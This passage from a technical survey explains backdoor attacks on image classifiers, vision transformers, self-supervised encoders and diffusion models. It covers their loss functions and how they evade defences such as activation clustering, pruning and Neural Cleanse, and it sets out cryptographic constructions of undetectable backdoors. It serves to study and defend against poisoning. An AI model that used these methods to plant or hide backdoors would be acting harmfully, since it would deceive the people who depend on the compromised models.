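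Two early defences look for such groups. Activation clustering divides the activations of the images the network assigns to one class into two clusters and checks whether the clusters are clearly separate. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which the activations of a class vary most and flags the images furthest out along it. In the example, this direction runs from one group to the other. Both defences need some images with the trigger, so they suit a defender who has the poisoned training data or monitors the inputs to a working system.

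An attacker can avoid both defences by moving triggered images to (6, 1), where the target class's ordinary images are. The network then has to suppress the features of the image's true class and also raise the target score.

### Penalising the separation

#### Wasserstein Backdoor

Doan, Lao and Li (2021), in *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*, extended *LIRA*, which trains a classifier together with a generator that computes a faint noise pattern for each image. Their new attack, Wasserstein Backdoor, trains the classifier f_θ as *LIRA* does but adds a second term to the generator's loss L. The attacker now looks for the generator *g* that minimises

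Σ L(f_θ(*x* + *g*(*x*)), target) + R(F_clean, F_triggered), with ‖*g*(*x*)‖∞ ≤ ε

F_clean and F_triggered are the penultimate-layer activations for images without and with the trigger. R is a distance between their distributions, so the generator has to find noise that changes the label without producing unusual activations.

The attack takes its name from the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other. For single numbers, it is easy to compute by sorting both lists and pairing the values in order. If a neuron's activations are 1, 2 and 3 for clean images and 9, 4 and 5 for triggered ones, the pairs are (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 9). The distance is the root mean square of the differences, √((9 + 9 + 36)/3) ≈ 4.2.

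Activations with 512 dimensions have no such ordering. A common solution is to project them onto many random directions, compute the distance along each one and combine the results. But most random directions are uninformative, so a reliable estimate takes 1,000 to 10,000 of them. Doan and colleagues instead use the directions given by the final layer's weights, one for each class. CIFAR-10 therefore needs only ten directions, and the estimates vary less.

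These ten directions cover only part of the 512-dimensional space. Doan and colleagues state that their measure is a valid distance between distributions, but it is zero when activations differ only at right angles to all ten directions. The attack works without such differences because they do not affect the label, but the penalty does not remove them, so a defender who examines all 512 dimensions could find them.

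As written, the penalty also compares triggered images with clean images of every class. If the two distributions were identical, the network would assign only about 10% of triggered CIFAR-10 images to the target class, the same share as for clean images. An attack with one target class therefore cannot succeed while bringing the penalty to zero. An attack that gives each class a different target can do both, because the overall distribution of labels stays the same. For a single target, the relevant comparison for a defender is between triggered images and clean images of the target class.

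The penalty also creates a conflict between the two levels, which *LIRA* avoided, because the generator now gives up some attack success to make the activations more similar. As in *LIRA*, Doan and colleagues first train the two networks alternately and then train the classifier alone, without computing how the best generator changes as the classifier changes.

With ε = 0.01 and a single target, the attack succeeded on 99% of images on all four datasets. Clean accuracy was the same as *LIRA*'s on three datasets and one point lower on Tiny ImageNet. To test activation clustering, Doan and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the two clusters match the clean and triggered images exactly and about 0 when the division is no better than random. In four combinations of network and dataset, the index was at least 0.979 for BadNets and at most 0.101 for Wasserstein Backdoor. An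 earlier attack that also tried to hide in feature space scored up to 0.642 and had a success rate as low as 74%.

The low scores suggest that few differences remained outside the ten directions, at least of a kind that clustering can find. The evidence that the penalty is responsible comes from plots. The clusters overlap with the penalty but separate clearly without it, so *LIRA*'s faint noise alone left a visible trace in feature space. Doan and colleagues also show overlapping scores for spectral signatures, but give no detection rate. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* notes that this design specifically targeted defences such as activation clustering, so success against them is weaker evidence of success against methods that examine the weights.

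#### DEFEAT

*DEFEAT* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) applies the penalty to the classifier instead of the trigger generator. It uses one noise pattern as the trigger for all images, with a penalty when the pattern's L2 norm exceeds a chosen limit. Before poisoning the network, it attaches small classifiers to several inner layers and trains them on clean images. While the network learns the backdoor, it penalises any difference between these classifiers' outputs for the same image with and without the trigger.

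This requires the inner layers to treat a ship with the trigger as a ship, while the final layer classifies it as an aeroplane. The network may be able to do both because each small classifier has only one output per class, which leaves most directions in feature space free to carry the trigger, as in Wasserstein Backdoor.

On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, DEFEAT succeeded on 99.0% of images. Zhao and colleagues then applied neural attention distillation, a defence in which a second network guides the fine-tuning of the inner layers. It cut DEFEAT's success rate to 80.0%, and those of five other attacks to between 7.5% and 36.0%. Zhao and colleagues do not report results for DEFEAT without its penalty on inner layers, so the trigger itself may account for some of this resistance.

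The trigger may also be larger than the stated limit. On CIFAR-10, the limit was an L2 norm of 1. But the reported peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is based on the average squared change, is 21.3 decibels, and that corresponds to an L2 norm of about 4.8.

### Spreading the backdoor over many channels

Even if an attacker matches activations, a defender can still find a few unusually sensitive channels. Xu and Koffas propose Grond, an attack designed to leave no such channels. Its trigger is the same kind as AdvDoor's, a single pattern limited to 8/255 under L∞. The attacker controls the training and adds the trigger only to training images of the target class, leaving their labels correct.

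During training, Grond repeatedly finds channels that are much more sensitive than the others in their layer, using the same measure as channel-Lipschitz pruning (CLP), and replaces their weights with average ones. The backdoor survives only if it relies on many moderately sensitive channels, which an outlier threshold tends to miss.

The table shows how often Grond succeeded on CIFAR-10 after each of the nine removal methods from the previous section.

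| Method | 5% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 92.9% |
| Fine-pruning | 99.7% | 91.0% |
| ANP | 94.0% | 84.0% |
| CLP | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| RNP | 85.2% | 84.6% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 94.3% | 83.0% |
| FT-SAM | 80.1% | 76.9% |
| I-BAU | 93.9% | 79.7% |
| FST | 99.9% | 92.7% |
| BTI-DBF(U) | 99.0% | 91.8% |

At the 5% rate, the attack's success rate averaged 91.71% after the four pruning methods and 93.44% after the five methods based on fine-tuning. Narcissus, the most resistant earlier attack, averaged 84.53% and 64.19%. FT-SAM was again the most effective defence, but it still left four out of five triggered images misclassified. It left a success rate of 71.8% on traffic signs and 95.1% on ImageNet200.

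The ImageNet200 result does not show that spreading the backdoor helped, because AdvDoor, which is not designed to hide in the weights, kept a success rate of 98.9% there after FT-SAM. A more informative comparison used an InceptionNeXt network on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of trigger. The success rate after FT-SAM was 2.4% with ordinary training and 92.0% with Grond's. This gap also makes it unlikely that the CIFAR-10 result is mainly an ordinary adversarial effect, because the trigger should then have worked about as well with either training method.

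Xu and Koffas also tried a defence that assumes access to the trigger. They removed the channels whose activations the trigger changed most, which had disabled ten earlier attacks with little loss of clean accuracy. With Grond, it reduced clean accuracy, so the network seems to use many of the same channels for the backdoor and for ordinary images.

A trigger that resembles features of the target class makes this sharing easier. When Xu and Koffas replaced Grond's pattern with random noise under the same limit, the attack succeeded on only 1.3% of images. They also added Grond's training step to other attacks and tested them against ANP. The step clearly helped BadNets, AdvDoor and Narcissus, among others, but did little for WaNet, IAD and Bpp. They again suspect that faint triggers have to rely on prominent features. AdvDoor's trigger is also faint, but its resemblance to the target class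 may explain why the step helped it.

A defender who has the training data may still find Grond's poisoned images. CT, a method that trains a network partly on randomly labelled clean images, disrupts what the network learns about ordinary objects but not what it learns about a trigger. An image is therefore suspicious if the network still gives it its dataset label. At a 5% poisoning rate, CT found 2,499 of 2,500 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 671 of 47,500 clean ones. At 2.5%, it found only 115 of 1,250 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 7,220 clean ones. Xu and Koffas attribute the failures to Grond's reliance on ordinary features of the target class, which CT also disrupts, but this does not explain why CT worked well at 5%. A customer who receives only the finished model cannot use CT.

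### Measuring traces in three places

Papers that propose an attack usually test it against defences the attack was designed to resist. In October 2026, Tajalli and colleagues compared ten attacks by the traces they leave in the image, the features and the network's parameters. Two of the authors, Xu and Picek, had also worked on Grond.

The experiments used four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette, which has larger photographs in ten classes. Most attacks ran at poisoning rates of 5% and 0.3%, with higher or lower rates where an attack needed them. The main comparison covers 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate on ResNet-18. Smaller tests cover VGG-16 and a vision transformer, which has no convolutional channels.

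Six of the attacks appeared in earlier sections. Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend include some correctly labelled triggered images in the training data and use a weaker trigger during training than afterwards, so that the network associates the trigger less strongly with the target class. DFST changes the style of the whole image. DFBA uses no training data and edits one channel in each layer of a trained network so that these channels pass on the signal from a patch.

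#### What they measured

Measures of the image include the norms and perceptual scores described earlier. In feature space, the silhouette score compares each image's distance to its own group, clean or triggered, with its distance to the other group. It is close to 1 when the groups form separate clusters and close to 0 when they overlap. Tajalli and colleagues also use the distance measure from Wasserstein Backdoor.

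They add a third measure, CDBI, because the silhouette score can be misleading. Images with *WaNet*'s trigger form several small groups, one for each original class. Treated as one cluster, they look badly scattered, but the relevant quantity is each group's distance from the target class. For each source class, CDBI adds the spread of its triggered images to the spread of the target class's clean images, then divides by the distance between the two groups' centres. It then averages the results over the source classes. For example, if the spreads are 2 and 1, the result is 0.5 when the centres are 6 apart and 3 when they are 1 apart, which indicates much more overlap.

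For the parameters, they use the upper bound on a channel's sensitivity and its trigger-activated change. Their new measure, TUP, combines the two because a sensitive channel can fail to respond to the trigger, and a channel that responds can have no effect on the output. TUP divides a channel's trigger-activated change in the backdoored network by the corresponding change in a clean network, then multiplies by the sensitivity bound. For example, a channel with a change of 6 in the backdoored network, a change of 2 in the clean one and a bound of 4 has a TUP of 12.

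#### No attack was quiet everywhere

The table shows each attack's average rank among the attacks on the same dataset, where 0 is the smallest trace and 1 the largest.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Image | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | data | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blended picture | data | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | training | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Bpp | training | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
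| Adap-Patch | data | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | data | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | data | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | training | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | finished model | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Bpp left the smallest trace in the image, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the parameters. No attack, and no family of similar attacks, had small traces in all three. Grond came closest, but its trace in the image was near the middle of the range. The ranks only compare these ten attacks with each other, so a defender could still find a trace that ranks low. The comparison leaves out Wasserstein Backdoor and DEFEAT.

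*WaNet* shows that a trigger can change the network's activations a lot while barely distorting the image. On Imagenette with 5% poisoned data, its distortion had an L2 norm of 2.9, compared with 13.8 for the blended picture. Its largest trigger-activated change was 64.0, compared with 6.2.

The results also depend on the measure. DFBA's edited channels produced a trigger-activated change of 413 on CIFAR-10, while no other attack exceeded 15. But DFBA had a lower TUP than BadNets, because TUP averages over all the channels of one layer, which dilutes the effect of a single extreme channel.

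#### How far the measures agree

Tajalli and colleagues checked whether different measures rank the 76 backdoored networks in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means identical order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The intervals account for the dependence between networks with the same attack.

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
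| Image with image | 0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Features with features | 0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Parameters with parameters | 0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Image with features | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Image with parameters | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
| Features with parameters | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

A small trace in the image therefore does not guarantee a small trace inside the network. Whether fainter triggers leave larger traces in the parameters remains uncertain, because the interval includes zero. One pair of measures, the trigger's L1 norm and TUP, does have a clear negative relation, with an interval from −0.80 to −0.47. But TUP is calculated by dividing by a clean network's response to the trigger, which tends to be greater for larger triggers, so the calculation may produce part of this relation.

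Some of the agreement within each group also arises because several measures are calculated from others. Without three of these derived measures, the average correlation is still 0.35 higher within groups than between them, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.52.

Individual values of the parameter measures are less reliable. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained four attacks with different random seeds, the sensitivity bound and the trigger-activated change typically varied by about 17%. The bound's ranking of the attacks also changed from run to run, while TUP's stayed the same. Feature-space rankings were similar for ResNet-18 and VGG-16 but agreed much less with those for the vision transformer. The parameter measures rely on convolutional channels, so they do not apply to the transformer.

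#### When a failed attack looks stealthy

A network may show little trigger-activated change because it has not learned the trigger. With 5% of Imagenette poisoned, Bpp succeeded on 73.6% of images, and its largest trigger-activated change was 59.2. With 0.3% poisoned, it succeeded on only 1.0%, and the largest change was 0.39, so this measure alone would make the failed attack look like the best hidden in the study.

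The effect appears even between runs of the same attack. *WaNet*'s success rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 63.6% to 99.8% across five runs, and the two runs with the lowest success rates also had the lowest TUP. Tajalli and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the success rate with every measurement of stealth.

To check their conclusions, they left out the 15 networks with success rates below 60%, and then the 25 with rates below 80%. Neither exclusion changed which attack was quietest in each of the three places. However, the stricter limit left only one network each for Adap-Patch and Grond, so they trained 14 more of each. In every run, Adap-Patch had a lower silhouette score than all 28 networks with four other attacks, and Grond had a lower sensitivity bound and TUP than those same 28. The four attacks did not include Narcissus, whose TUP on CIFAR-10 was nearly as low as Grond's.

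The networks with the smallest traces in their features and parameters had lower success rates. This trade-off was almost absent in the image, where Bpp and DFBA combined the smallest traces with success rates close to 100%.

#### Do defences find the same traces?

Tajalli and colleagues also ran ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette to test whether attacks with small traces evaded them more often, after allowing for differences between the datasets and for how well each attack worked before the defence was applied. The answer depended on the defence. For methods that reconstruct a trigger, evasion was most closely related to traces in the image; for methods that look for unusual activations, to traces in the features; and for pruning and repair methods, to traces in the parameters.

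This supports the idea that the measurements capture something a defender can use. However, no measure predicted the results of all ten defences, and evading one defence doesn't show that a backdoor left no trace. A customer who has only the finished model has fewer options, because the sensitivity bound is the only measure in the study that needs neither the trigger nor any data.

#### Grond on a second test

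The study partly confirms the original claims for Grond. On CIFAR-10, at a poisoning rate of 5%, the Grond network had a sensitivity bound of 3.6, compared with 6.1 for a clean network, so Grond's training did suppress the most sensitive channels. An unusually low bound could make a defender suspicious, but pruning methods such as CLP target only high values.

Tajalli and colleagues found the attack less successful than Xu and Koffas had originally reported. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was 92.9% at a poisoning rate of 5% and 76.6% at 0.3%, compared with 98.0% and 90.1% in the original paper. On CIFAR-100 it reached only 58.7%, although the attacker had poisoned 70% of the target class. On Imagenette it reached 60.2% with 5% of the data poisoned and 1.8% with 0.3%. The original paper's results on other datasets, 95.4% on traffic signs and 94.1% on ImageNet200, therefore do not carry over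 to every image dataset.

Whether Grond is also hidden in feature space depends on the poisoning rate. Xu and Koffas based their claim that it is hidden mainly on plots of a network with 0.5% poisoned data, in which triggered images mix with the target class. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured a CDBI of 5.81 at 0.3%, which indicates strong overlap, but only 0.87 at 5%, close to the 0.74 for the blended picture. The average success rates of 91.71% and 93.44% after removal come from the 5% setting, where the features separate more clearly. The ten defences in the new study do not include FT-SAM, which weakened Grond most in the original tests.

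### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All the attacks so far have evaded particular defences, and a better defence might find them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker could rule out every practical defence of a given kind. They call a backdoor undetectable if no test that runs in feasible time (formally, time polynomial in the size of the problem) can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The attacker keeps a secret key, which can be used to change any input slightly so that the model gives it a different label.

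The definition has two versions. In the black-box version, the defender can only submit inputs and observe the answers. In the white-box version, the defender can read the whole model.

#### A signature hidden in the input

The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature checker to an existing classifier and treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. In a loan application, for example, the signature could be in the least significant digits of the numbers. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise, it gives its normal one.

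If the signature scheme is secure, a defender who submits inputs has practically no chance of finding a valid signature. Even someone who has seen inputs with the trigger cannot make a new one. But as Eggen and colleagues point out, a defender who can read the weights can easily find the checker. This design also adds a component to the network, which an attacker cannot do in *BadNets* because the network must have the architecture the user specified.

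#### A direction hidden in random weights

The white-box constructions apply to simpler networks in which the first layer's weights are random and stay fixed. In one of them, hidden neuron *i* has a weight vector *g*ᵢ and outputs the positive part of ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩. The classifier compares the neurons' combined activation with a threshold. An honest trainer draws each *g*ᵢ from a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction. The attacker draws it from a distribution with covariance

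*I* + θνν^T

Here *I* is the covariance of the honest distribution, and ν is a secret unit vector with only a few nonzero entries. The variance is 1 + θ along ν and 1 in every direction perpendicular to it. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds λν to the input.

Let θ = 3 and λ = 0.5, and suppose the input has length 1 and no component along ν. Without the trigger, the average activation is 0.40 in both networks. The trigger raises it to 0.56 in the backdoored network but only to 0.45 in the clean one. With a threshold of 0.5, the trigger changes the label only in the backdoored network.

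To detect the backdoor, the defender has to notice that the weights vary slightly more in one unknown direction. Random weights also vary more in some directions by chance, which hides a small difference. There are about 2 × 10⁵¹ ways to choose 20 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, too many to check one by one. Finding such a direction is called sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA, and the proof assumes that no efficient method solves it for suitable values of θ and the other settings. Eggen and colleagues add that the guarantee is somewhat weaker than the usual cryptographic one, because a test's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the problem grows, but not as fast as cryptographers normally require.

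The other white-box construction changes only the random numbers in a method called random Fourier features. Its proof relies on the hardness of a different problem, continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain lattice problems. In both constructions, the attacker runs the agreed training method on the agreed data. The defender may inspect the data, the finished model and the random numbers without finding the backdoor.

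#### What this leaves to defenders

The proofs rule out tests that distinguish the models, but not every way of making a backdoor harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three approaches:

- **Verifying the training.** The provider proves that it ran the agreed procedure correctly. Because the attack needs only tampered random numbers, the customer also has to supply them or make sure that they are genuine. Such proofs cost much more than the training itself, and they do not help a customer who relies on the provider to design the procedure.
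- **Training further.** A few steps of gradient descent might disrupt a backdoor that nobody can detect. The signature backdoor can be built to survive them. Whether the white-box backdoors can also survive is an open question.
- **Adding noise to inputs.** Averaging the answers over noisy copies of an input can cancel the trigger, but only if the defender knows a limit on its size. An attacker who knows the noise can use a larger trigger, and noise strong enough to cancel that one may ruin the classifier.

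Customers who train the model themselves also avoid the problem, at least if the data and software are trustworthy. The white-box results do not cover ordinary image classifiers, in which training adjusts the weights of every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoned data is unlikely to produce an undetectable backdoor, because spectral methods can find the traces it leaves.

#### The extension to modern image networks

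In May 2026, Eggen and colleagues adapted the idea of a hidden direction to ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. They chose a direction in feature space that separates two classes, then changed the weights near the output, but not the architecture, to strengthen the network's response along it. They then optimised an input pattern that moves images of one source class in this direction, towards the target class.

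The table shows five of their 16 tests. The medical images show blood cells and body tissue.

| Network and images | Trigger's success on clean model | Trigger's success on backdoored model | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, blood cells | 19% | 96% | 98% → 98% |
| ResNet-18, deer to horse | 64% | 90% | 94% → 89% |
| ResNet-18, tissue | 53% | 85% | 93% → 84% |
| Transformer, blood cells | 0% | 89% | 99% → 99% |
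| Transformer, car to truck | 91% | 95% | 95% → 94% |

Changing the weights clearly helped in some cases. In five of the 16 tests, however, the trigger already succeeded on at least 80% of images in the clean model, so it acted mostly as an adversarial example. Eggen and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as negligible, but with ResNet-18 it was at least three percentage points in six of eight tests.

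Eggen and colleagues conjecture that no practical test can detect the changed weights, but they do not prove it. The proof for random networks does not carry over, because trained weights follow no known distribution. The secret direction is also easier to find than in the original construction, where it is random, because a defender could estimate it from the boundary between two classes. The defender would still need to know how much variation along that direction is normal. Comparison with similar clean networks might show this, but they assume that the customer lacks the data, computing power or expertise to train them.

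Eggen and colleagues' tests against defences only partly support the conjecture. Pruning, clipping large weights and adding noise to the weights left the backdoors with success rates between 35% and 100% when clean accuracy was allowed to fall by at most five points. Neural Cleanse detected none of the backdoors, but it tends to miss those that affect only one source class. They did not test FT-SAM or CLP. They also stress that the conjecture concerns the weights and not the input pattern, which a defender may still detect when someone uses it.

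*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that a backdoor can be hidden in the weights of a trained image classifier. The method adds random noise to the weights and hides the backdoor's direction in it, so that finding the backdoor is as hard as detecting a sparse PCA signal. The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean one that has the same kind of noise. Eggen and colleagues object that trained weights don't normally look like those of either model. The proof leaves open whether a defender could detect the noise itself and reject the model because of it.

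#### Backdoors planted only through labels

An attacker who can only poison data has less scope for cryptographic hiding, even though a secret key might seem to stop anyone else from reconstructing the rule that decides whether an input carries the trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors in which the model learns this rule only through the labels of training examples.

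Kaneko proves that a backdoor cannot also be hidden inside the network, because a training procedure that plants the rule has to learn it from the labelled examples. A defender with the same number of examples can run the same procedure and obtain a model that recognises the trigger just as accurately. If the attacker's model misses at most 5% of triggered inputs and reacts to at most 1% of ordinary ones, the defender's model is wrong on at most 5% of inputs. The attacker therefore cannot use such a procedure to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

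The defender needs examples that show which inputs activate the backdoor, and a customer who has never seen the trigger has none. The theorem also concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor. It does not apply when the attacker edits the weights, tampers with the random numbers or optimises the poisoned inputs, so it does not rule out the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues. Nor does it cover clean-label attacks such as Grond, because they teach the network the trigger through altered images and leave the labels correct.

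## Do these methods work beyond image classifiers?

Most of the attacks so far target convolutional image classifiers. They limit the norm of the trigger's pixel changes, and some also aim the trigger at a chosen neuron or a direction in feature space. Attackers have adapted both ideas to other kinds of models, whose inputs may not be images and whose defenders may look for different signs of a backdoor.

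### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches. For example, an image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and adds one extra token that it uses to predict the label after the last layer. In every layer, a step called attention updates each token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The weights depend on the image and give a rough map of the patches the model relies on.

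Early attacks on these models optimised a patch to attract as much attention as possible, much as the Trojaning attack optimised a trigger to strongly activate a chosen neuron. The trigger shows up as a bright spot on the attention map, and several defences look for such spots.

#### Placing the trigger where the model already looks

*Attention-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wang, Wang and Jing, 2025) presents AIBA, an attack that avoids drawing the model's attention to a new part of the image. The attacker finds the 24 patches that already receive the most attention and adds the same faint pattern to each, changing no pixel value by more than 4/255. The attacker optimises the pattern only to produce the target label, because the pattern does not need to attract attention.

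The pattern has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values, so the 24 copies alter about 12% of the image's values and have a combined L2 norm of at most 2.1. Their positions vary with the image's content.

The attacker controls training and updates the trigger and the model in turn within every batch. On ImageNet, with 10% of the data poisoned, one pass of fine-tuning produced an attack success rate of 99.97% and reduced clean accuracy only from 81.80% to 81.54%. The success rate was still 99.82% with a limit of 2/255, and 99.76% with the trigger on only four patches. As with SIBA, part of this success may be an ordinary adversarial effect.

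Wang and colleagues measure how much a trigger disturbs attention by adding up the absolute differences between the attention maps of the clean and triggered image. This sum averaged 0.078 for AIBA and between 0.40 and 0.50 for three attacks designed to attract attention, but only 0.011 for *WaNet*, which does not take attention into account. They argue that *WaNet*'s maps still contain visible anomalies, and AIBA did better on two other measures of similarity between the maps.

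Of the two transformer defences tested, one covers the most-attended patches with black squares. Covering eight patches left the attack success rate at 99.3%, and covering 16 cut it to 85.2% while lowering clean accuracy to 77.5%. But covering 16 still leaves about eight trigger patches uncovered, and four were enough for an attack trained with only four. The test therefore shows that covering part of the trigger fails, but it doesn't show whether the model would still respond if a defender covered all of it.

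The other defence repeatedly removes random patches from an image and flags the image if its label changes unusually often. It flagged at most 3.8% of triggered images and about 10% of clean ones. Triggered images were therefore less likely than clean ones to have unstable labels, the opposite of what the defence relies on.

#### Adding attention to the objective

*PASTA*, from April 2026, penalises changes in attention directly. Its trigger is a faint pattern the size of one patch. For an image *x* and its triggered version *x*′, the attacker looks for the pattern that minimises

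L(*f*(*x*′), target) + λ₁‖A(*x*′) − A(*x*)‖₂ + λ₂‖*x*′ − *x*‖₂

where A is the attention map and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the two penalties. The model's training loss contains the same attention term, so the model also learns to keep its attention unchanged. The attacker makes three passes for the trigger and five for the model, and repeats this 20 times.

The penalties compete with the attack. On a small transformer, raising both weights from the lowest to the highest values tested cut the attack success rate from 99.7% to 10.8%. (The paper's formulas and its printed algorithm disagree about which weight belongs to which penalty.)

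*PASTA* also uses a property of transformers that convolutional networks largely lack. When the attacker trains a transformer with a trigger in one patch, the same trigger often works in other patches. In a small convolutional network, moving the trigger by a few pixels disabled it, and the success rate averaged over all positions was only about 10%. In the transformer, a trigger trained in the central patch had an average success rate over all 196 positions of 67.0% at norm 0.5, 79.8% at norm 1 and 98.9% at norm 4, so fainter triggers carried over less well. The full attack therefore trains with nine positions. Its success rate, averaged over all positions, was between 97.7% and 99.99% on four datasets, with 1% or 2% of the data poisoned.

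The attacker can also put the trigger in several patches at once, which makes it much harder to disrupt. The table shows attack success rates on photographs from ten ImageNet classes.

| Defence applied to each input | Trigger in one patch | Trigger in ten patches |
|---|---|---|
| Removing random patches | 38.2% | 92.6% |
| Shuffling patches | 43.0% | 92.2% |
| Covering the most-attended location | 57.4% | 100% |
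| Light blurring (3 × 3 filter) | 62.3% | 100% |
| Stronger blurring (5 × 5 filter) | 1.2% | 4.5% |

The stronger blur almost eliminated the attack and lowered clean accuracy by just over one percentage point. The blur was less effective on CIFAR-10, where the attack still succeeded 27.5% of the time with one patch and 82.2% with ten.

The paper measures the trigger's faintness for a single patch, but its ten-patch results use a trigger with an L2 norm about 3.2 times as large. The scale of the norms is also unclear. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a 16 × 16 colour patch cannot have an L2 norm above √768 ≈ 27.7, but the paper gives 42.2 for a BadNets patch of this size. Its value of 2.1 for the new trigger on the same images is therefore not comparable with AIBA's.

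Some defences for convolutional networks did not work on transformers. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor, giving the model an anomaly index below 2, although it detected a BadNets patch with an index of 7.05. When the pruning method ANP disabled 10% of the neurons, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 27.6%, but the attack success rate fell by only 10.6 points.

### Self-supervised encoders

A self-supervised encoder learns from images without labels. Training applies random changes, called augmentations, to each image, such as cropping it, shifting its colours or turning it grey, and adjusts the encoder to give the altered versions similar features. Someone else can later train a small classifier on the encoder's features with few labelled images, and if the encoder contains a backdoor, the classifier inherits it.

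In 2025, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* that faint triggers designed for labelled training worked poorly on self-supervised encoders. They inserted the triggers with an existing method that retrains a finished encoder. Across six combinations of datasets, *WaNet*'s distortion succeeded on an average of only 10.9% of images, compared with 96.9% for a visible patch in a related attack.

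Their explanation is that the encoder has learned to ignore changes like these. For example, if the trigger turns an image grey and greying is also one of the augmentations, a perfectly trained encoder gives the grey and coloured versions the same features. No classifier built on those features can then react to the trigger. Zhang and colleagues prove this for any trigger that is itself an augmentation.

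The theorem does not strictly cover *WaNet*, because the augmentations do not include the distortion it uses. The paper that presents the theorem argues that a trained encoder also ignores changes that merely resemble augmentations. It shows that an encoder had trouble separating images with *WaNet*'s trigger from augmented images, and that the two groups overlap in a plot of the features. The argument is plausible, but this evidence covers only one trigger and one encoder.

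Their own attack, INACTIVE, uses a generator that computes a trigger for each image. The attacker controls the encoder, knows its augmentations and has a few reference images of the target class, but does not control the later classifier. The generator's objective has three parts:

- Triggered images should look like the originals, as measured by SSIM, LPIPS and two other scores. These scores take the place of a norm limit.
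- Triggered images should differ from augmented ones in hue, saturation and brightness.
- The encoder should give triggered images features similar to those of the reference images. These features take the place of the chosen neuron's target activation.

The attacker updates the generator and the encoder in turn. In the same six settings, the attack succeeded on 99.1% of images on average. For encoders trained on CIFAR-10, the reported peak signal-to-noise ratio of 35.9 decibels corresponds to a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 0.9 on a 32 × 32 image. A faint trigger can therefore still backdoor an encoder. The generator adapts to the encoder while *WaNet*'s distortion is fixed, so comparing the two attacks does not show how much of the improvement comes from avoiding the augmentations.

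Zhang and colleagues tested several defences made for encoders. DECREE searches for a small trigger, as Neural Cleanse does, and flags an encoder if the recovered trigger's relative L1 size is below 0.1. The sizes for INACTIVE were between 0.15 and 0.39, so DECREE missed all six backdoored encoders. Beatrix looks for unusual features in individual images. On CIFAR-10, it caught 499 of 500 images with a visible patch, but none of 500 with INACTIVE's trigger.

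### Image generators

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. In a backdoored diffusion model, the trigger is a pattern δ added to the starting noise. The model generates ordinary images unless δ is present, in which case it generates an image the attacker chose in advance. Attack success rate here means the share of triggered runs that produce a close match to the attacker's image.

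Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, compute the trigger on a clean model before poisoning it. They look for a pattern that already steers the clean model towards the chosen image, so that less training is needed to complete the backdoor. If *z* is the starting noise and *x*\* is the chosen image, the search minimises the average of

‖*a*(*t*)*x*\* + *b*(*t*)*z* − M(*z* + δ, *t*)‖₂²

over random noise and random stages *t*. M(*z* + δ, *t*) is the partly denoised image that the model has produced by stage *t*. The sum *a*(*t*)*x*\* + *b*(*t*)*z* is the chosen image with the amount of noise appropriate to that stage. The whole denoising path thus takes the place of the chosen neuron.

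The trigger has the same two kinds of limit as SIBA's. No entry may exceed 0.15 in absolute value, and at most 20% of the entries may be nonzero. After each gradient descent step, the search clips entries to 0.15 in absolute value and then keeps only the largest 20%. Entries at the 0.15 limit are tied, so selecting by size does not identify which of them matter most.

These limits are meant to make the trigger hard to detect statistically, rather than hard to see as on a photograph, because users do not normally look at the starting noise. For a 32 × 32 colour image, the noise has a typical length of √3,072 ≈ 55, while the trigger's L2 norm is at most √614 × 0.15 ≈ 3.7. Someone who knew the trigger could still detect it quite reliably at that maximum size. Measured along the trigger's direction, ordinary noise has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger moves the average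 to 3.7. A threshold halfway between the two averages would be wrong only about 3% of the time, so the trigger stays hidden only if the defender cannot work out its direction.

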